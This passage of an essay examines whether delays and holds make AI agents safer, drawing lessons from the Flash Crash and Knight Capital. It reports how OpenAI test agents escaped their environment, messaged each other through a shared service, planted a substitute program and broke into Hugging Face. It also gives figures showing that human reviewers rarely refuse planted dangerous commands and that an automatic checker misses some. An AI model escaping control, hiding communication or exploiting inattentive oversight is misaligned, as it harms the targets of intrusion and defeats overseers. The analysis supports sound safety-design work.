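Many investors also had *stop-loss orders*, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to set off the next one. The exchange's software checks for such chains. At 2:45:28 p.m. it detected one that would have moved the price by more than six points and paused E-mini trading for five seconds, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators.

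During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. When trading resumed, the price recovered. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told investigators that it rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

The five-second pause was apparently long enough for buyers to come forward, though far too short for a person to investigate anything. Nobody had to work out which order had caused the trouble. One recovery can't prove that the pause was responsible, but an advisory committee later concluded that it had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports the committee's warning that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event.

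The pause covered only the E-mini, and some shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Exchanges later cancelled trades at such extreme prices, so there was still time to undo these trades after they were completed.

The New York Stock Exchange has its own mechanism for slowing trade in a volatile share. On the day of the crash, other exchanges could still trade at full speed, and some orders bypassed the delay by going there. Some people argued that this made the falls worse, while others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers. The regulators' preliminary report left the question open.

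### Knight Capital's missing stop

Knight Capital's losses in 2012 built up over 45 minutes of trading that nothing paused. A faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, because its program could no longer detect when an order had been filled and kept sending more. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) faults Knight for having no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones.

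Knight's unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million cap on its positions, but Knight hadn't connected the cap to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold. At the average rate, those positions would have reached the $2 million cap in about a second. The final loss of $460 million was roughly 7% of the positions, so an automatic stop at the cap might have limited the loss to around $140,000.

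Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved to stop quoting prices after its first trade, a very tight rate limit, but didn't consider whether its other systems needed a similar stop.

### Why agents are harder to pause than markets

Companies can give their agents the automatic stop that Knight lacked with little change. A stop after 50 emails or 1,000 deleted files doesn't depend on anyone reading a message in time. The five-second pause is harder to copy because it gave other traders time to correct the problem. Nobody steps in when an agent pauses for five seconds, so the agent carries on as before. Its pause needs to last until someone has reviewed what it was doing.

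Thresholds are also easier to set in markets, where an exchange can use index points and a broker can use dollars. An agent's emails, file deletions and password changes don't add up to a single number, so a company has to choose a separate limit for each. An agent that stays just below every limit can still do a lot of damage.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm. A five-second pause in trading leaves a market much as it was, but a customer database that is only half moved to a new system may not work at all. Someone has to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop.

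Most of Knight's losses were financial, and the company could sell the shares it didn't want. If an agent emails fifty patients' records to strangers before reaching its email limit, those patients have no such remedy. A limit on the number of emails also doesn't stop a single message with the entire patient list attached. To prevent that, the clinic would have to limit how many patients' records can be sent out in an hour, and count the records in each email before it goes out.

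## Whether anyone uses the time a delay provides

An automatic cap works without anyone watching, but most holds and recovery windows help only if somebody notices the failure in time. The invented example of catch rates used a 90% chance that someone able to recognise a signal would see it once it appeared. For people who approve an agent's routine actions, the real figure can be far lower.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

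OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym, and the models went looking for the answers. Neither company had an enforced delay, but both had days to act on signs of trouble.

OpenAI's technical report traces the events back well before July. Hugging Face published a timeline of the events from its side, which the IT company noze summarises in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

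| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
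| 19–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked its models to the intrusion |

On 27 June, the on-call staff had a signal and time to investigate it. They traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory, a shared service that supplies software packages, to leave each other messages and move through the network. They still advised that there was no need to stop the run, perhaps because odd behaviour seemed normal in a hacking test. If the scan had been held for a day, the same people would probably have let it go ahead.

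An internal team at OpenAI had seen signs even earlier, in late May, when it noticed agents leaving messages and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. Yet in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI took Artifactory offline only after the agents had made it fail.

According to noze, the roughly 17,600 recorded actions ran from 2:28 a.m. UTC on Thursday 9 July to 2:14 p.m. on Monday 13 July, and the last came after the security team had cut off network access. Several security tools produced signals during those four and a half days, but nobody connected them into a clear warning while the attack was under way.

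Hugging Face had less time than this suggests, because the agents spent most of the first two days escaping from OpenAI's environment and looking around. According to OpenAI's log, they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 4:38 a.m. on Saturday, about 58 hours before the end. By 10:43 that night, they had used a stolen credential to get administrator access to several groups of servers. If Hugging Face had put a 24-hour hold on that access, with a go-ahead rule, the hold would have expired late on Sunday.

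In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerts so that they call in a responder within minutes of a serious signal, on any day of the week. This suggests the alerts didn't reliably do so during the intrusion.

Someone who glanced at the log might even have felt reassured, because most of the actions "went nowhere", according to Hugging Face (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Together, though, the actions gradually opened a way in.

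OpenAI took longer to work out what had happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended and 23 days after the first alert about the scanning, OpenAI found evidence that its agents might be responsible.

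### Prompts that wait as long as the user likes

The staff at OpenAI and Hugging Face had many other things to watch. A person asked to approve one specific action might do better, especially with no time limit. Claude Code provides some evidence, because until August 2026 it asked most users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. If lack of time were the only problem reviewers had, an approval step like this should work very well.

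Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts, and its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that anyone was careless. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, somebody had to plant commands they should refuse.

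Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command partway through each session of a coding study. A research vendor had hired the 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% when the tester had already answered 50 or more prompts.

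Replacing the 90% in the invented example with 13.6% cuts the chance that a 48-hour delay catches a fast failure from 68% to about 10%. The comparison is fair only for holds, because recovery windows also give people evidence of the outcome and should catch more failures.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts, so it had a reason to want people to do badly. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, and a developer with years of work at risk would probably read more carefully. Yan's participants blocked over half of the actions that went beyond the user's request, but judging actions was their whole task. For the testers, each prompt interrupted another task, which is closer to how most people would encounter a notice about a held action.

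The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or technical approach rather than danger, but they still show that people will read what an agent proposes when it comes in a form they care about and before there is any work to interrupt. A company with one hour of a manager's time would probably do better to use it for reviewing the plan than for reviewing 60 separate commands.

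### Stepping in while the agent works

Some people prefer to let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study that measured how often they do this across millions of interactions.

| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with no manual approval at all | About 20% | Over 40% |
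| Turns the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work Claude does from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or has to stop. Anthropic thinks experienced users no longer check each action in advance, but watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

That may be right, but the higher interruption rate could also have a simpler cause. Users who have stopped refusing actions in advance will have more bad ones to interrupt. Either way, we can't calculate what share of harmful actions people catch, because the study doesn't include the number they missed.

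Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue on their own. A correction may well prevent harm, but a user who interrupts because the agent is slow isn't reviewing its actions for safety.

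Short tasks are easier to watch than long ones. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can wait for it to finish. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch for that long. Human involvement also falls with complexity at companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Agents therefore get less supervision on the tasks where a mistake has the most time to spread.

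On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. A question is a good way to get a user's attention, because the work doesn't continue until the user answers.

### Making people wait before they decide

People might think harder if they couldn't answer straight away. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with one that had fewer but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

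Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. One made them wait 30 seconds, with a message that the AI was processing the image. Another made them answer on their own before they saw the suggestion, then let them change their answer. The third hid the suggestion until they clicked a button.

| People who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
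|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the three designs taken together more than tripled the share of correct answers, from 8% to 27%. The share of people who chose the wrong ingredient the AI suggested fell from 64% to 48%. People using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all questions, the designs made no significant difference.

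The results don't show that waiting alone changed anyone's decision. Buçinca and colleagues mainly report results for the three designs as a group, and found no significant differences between them. The 30-second wait may have worked as well as the other two designs, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. They do cite earlier research in which a slower algorithm made its users more accurate.

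Even if the wait did work, it came at a different point than a hold on an agent does. The participants waited before they saw the AI's answer so that they could form their own view. A reviewer notified of a held action sees the agent's proposal first, so she has no view of her own to compare it with. She may then wait an hour with her mind already made up.

A system could copy the useful part by first asking reviewers what they expect. In the earlier example about old customer records, it could ask the manager roughly how many records the clean-up should affect. The notice would show 18,400 only after she had typed 900. This idea extrapolates from a study about food, but asking takes a few seconds and seems worth trying for large or irreversible actions.

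It wouldn't suit every action. Participants tended to give worse ratings to the designs that helped them most, and if a company imposes a tiresome wait on every small action, its staff will probably look for a way to turn it off. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among them, the share who got the whole answer right despite a wrong suggestion rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

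### How a delay can reassure without protecting

A delay that nobody uses can be worse than no delay if it makes people less careful. This can happen in at least five ways, and the evidence for them varies.

| What goes wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the job of looking | Strong. Staff ignored Knight Capital's emails, and signals at Hugging Face went unused |
| Silence means "go ahead" | Follows from the rule itself. Low scrutiny makes it matter more |
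| Another route has no delay | Strong. Railway's API skipped the wait that its dashboard imposed |
| What runs differs from what the reviewer saw | Some. OpenAI's agents planted a substitute program, but apparently it never ran |
| People give the agent more access because a delay exists | Indirect |

If a hold with a go-ahead rule produces no cancellations for a year, the company might conclude that its agent is reliable, even if nobody has read the notices. It can check whether anyone is reading them by copying Anthropic's experiment and occasionally planting a notice about a harmful action that the system won't carry out. If nobody cancels the action, the company learns that its hold doesn't work.

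Users often choose to let commands bypass approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules cover anything written in Python, which in practice permits almost any action, including deleting files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. A company that sees "requires approval" in the settings may not know how few actions still need it.

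The fourth problem appeared on 9 July during the OpenAI tests, when an agent tricked Artifactory into storing a program that the agent controlled under the name of a trusted one. Anyone who approved a request for the trusted program would have seen its name but could have received the agent's program instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran it.

A longer hold leaves more time for such a swap, because the file can change after the reviewer has read it. The system should save the exact file when the hold begins and run that copy, or cancel the action if the file has changed. Scripts raise the same issue, because a reviewer can't tell what "cleanup.py" does from the harmless-looking command that runs it. Anthropic's automatic checker is supposed to judge the contents of a script the agent has written, not just the command that runs it.

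It is harder to tell whether a delay makes people give an agent more access. People do give agents more access as they gain experience, but that could come from familiarity, better models or boredom with the prompts. Companies also hand over more work when they have an automatic check. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight under auto mode, and Garner Health has made it the default for all 550 employees. This may be sensible if the check works well, but a delay deserves the same trust only if somebody has measured how much it catches.

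Few companies seem to have tested how they would respond to an AI incident. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports on a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Nineteen used agents, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had tested their response to an incident involving AI or an agent, and eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across different systems.

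A survey of only 25 people is too small to give a reliable percentage for companies in general. But the second gap is a particular problem for recovery windows, because somebody may notice a failure a week before the window closes and still not know which records, payments and messages to reverse.

### Letting software use the time

Delays can still be useful when no person uses the time, because an automatic checker can use it instead. Anthropic also tested the checker in Claude Code's auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its experiment. The checker blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early on. In the invented example, replacing the human reviewer's 13.6% with the checker's 89% raises the chance of a catch from about 10% back to 68%.

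Human review added almost nothing to what the checker caught. The testers refused six commands that the checker allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%.

The checker is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read, so that neither can sway it. It first gives every doubtful action a quick yes-or-no check. If that check flags the action, the checker runs a second one, in which it reasons at more length.

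| Anthropic's tests | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes and got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer review made the checker far less annoying, but it also let dangerous actions through more often. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. With only 52 real cases, the true share of dangerous actions missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

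Holding the actions on which the two checks disagree for a person to review would probably catch few dangerous ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 ordinary actions and 10 dangerous ones. At the rates in Anthropic's tests, the quick check would flag about 850 of the ordinary actions and nine of the dangerous ones, and the second check would then clear about 810 of those ordinary actions and one of those dangerous ones. The reviewer would have to find one dangerous action among about 811, and someone who performed like the testers would probably approve it.

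The time would be better used for work that software can do without the user, such as saving a copy of whatever the agent is about to overwrite, or running the command on test data and counting what changes. The software could also show the user one specific question, such as whether she meant to overwrite the project's history. These steps take seconds or minutes, so they don't justify a two-day wait for every action.

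Anthropic doesn't recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of important systems. It says the checker is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually examines every action. The experiment suggests that such people are rare, at least after the first 50 prompts. It would make sense to limit human review to a handful of actions a week, so that people may still be fresh enough to read them.

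Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. This leaves some of the most suspicious sessions to the user, who is the less reliable reviewer. Users may pay more attention to these prompts because they are unusual, but the prompts should explain why the checker blocked the actions so that users don't mistake them for routine requests.

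Automatic checks can also fail when they are needed. At Hugging Face, a language model that sorted through security signals eventually connected them and exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI to analyse the log in hours instead of the usual days. But the first models it tried blocked its requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and the models' safety rules didn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and advises others to have such a model ready in advance.

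Simple scanning wouldn't have been enough either, because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. noze notes that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Finding the rest required working out how the agents had encoded the data. A recovery window can leave time for this kind of slow investigation, provided that a person or an automated system starts it.

OpenAI has since begun using software to monitor its models' reasoning and actions during tests, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In effect, this replaces a go-ahead rule, which lets activity continue when nobody reaches a conclusion, with something close to a drop rule, which stops it.

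Under the new rule, the staff can act before they understand the problem. Half an hour would be far too short to understand an attack that Hugging Face needed hours to reconstruct, even with AI. On 27 June, the staff could let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but the alert was real.

OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but someone would still have had to respond to the page. The company is developing a system that would stop a test if the people it pages don't respond within a short time.
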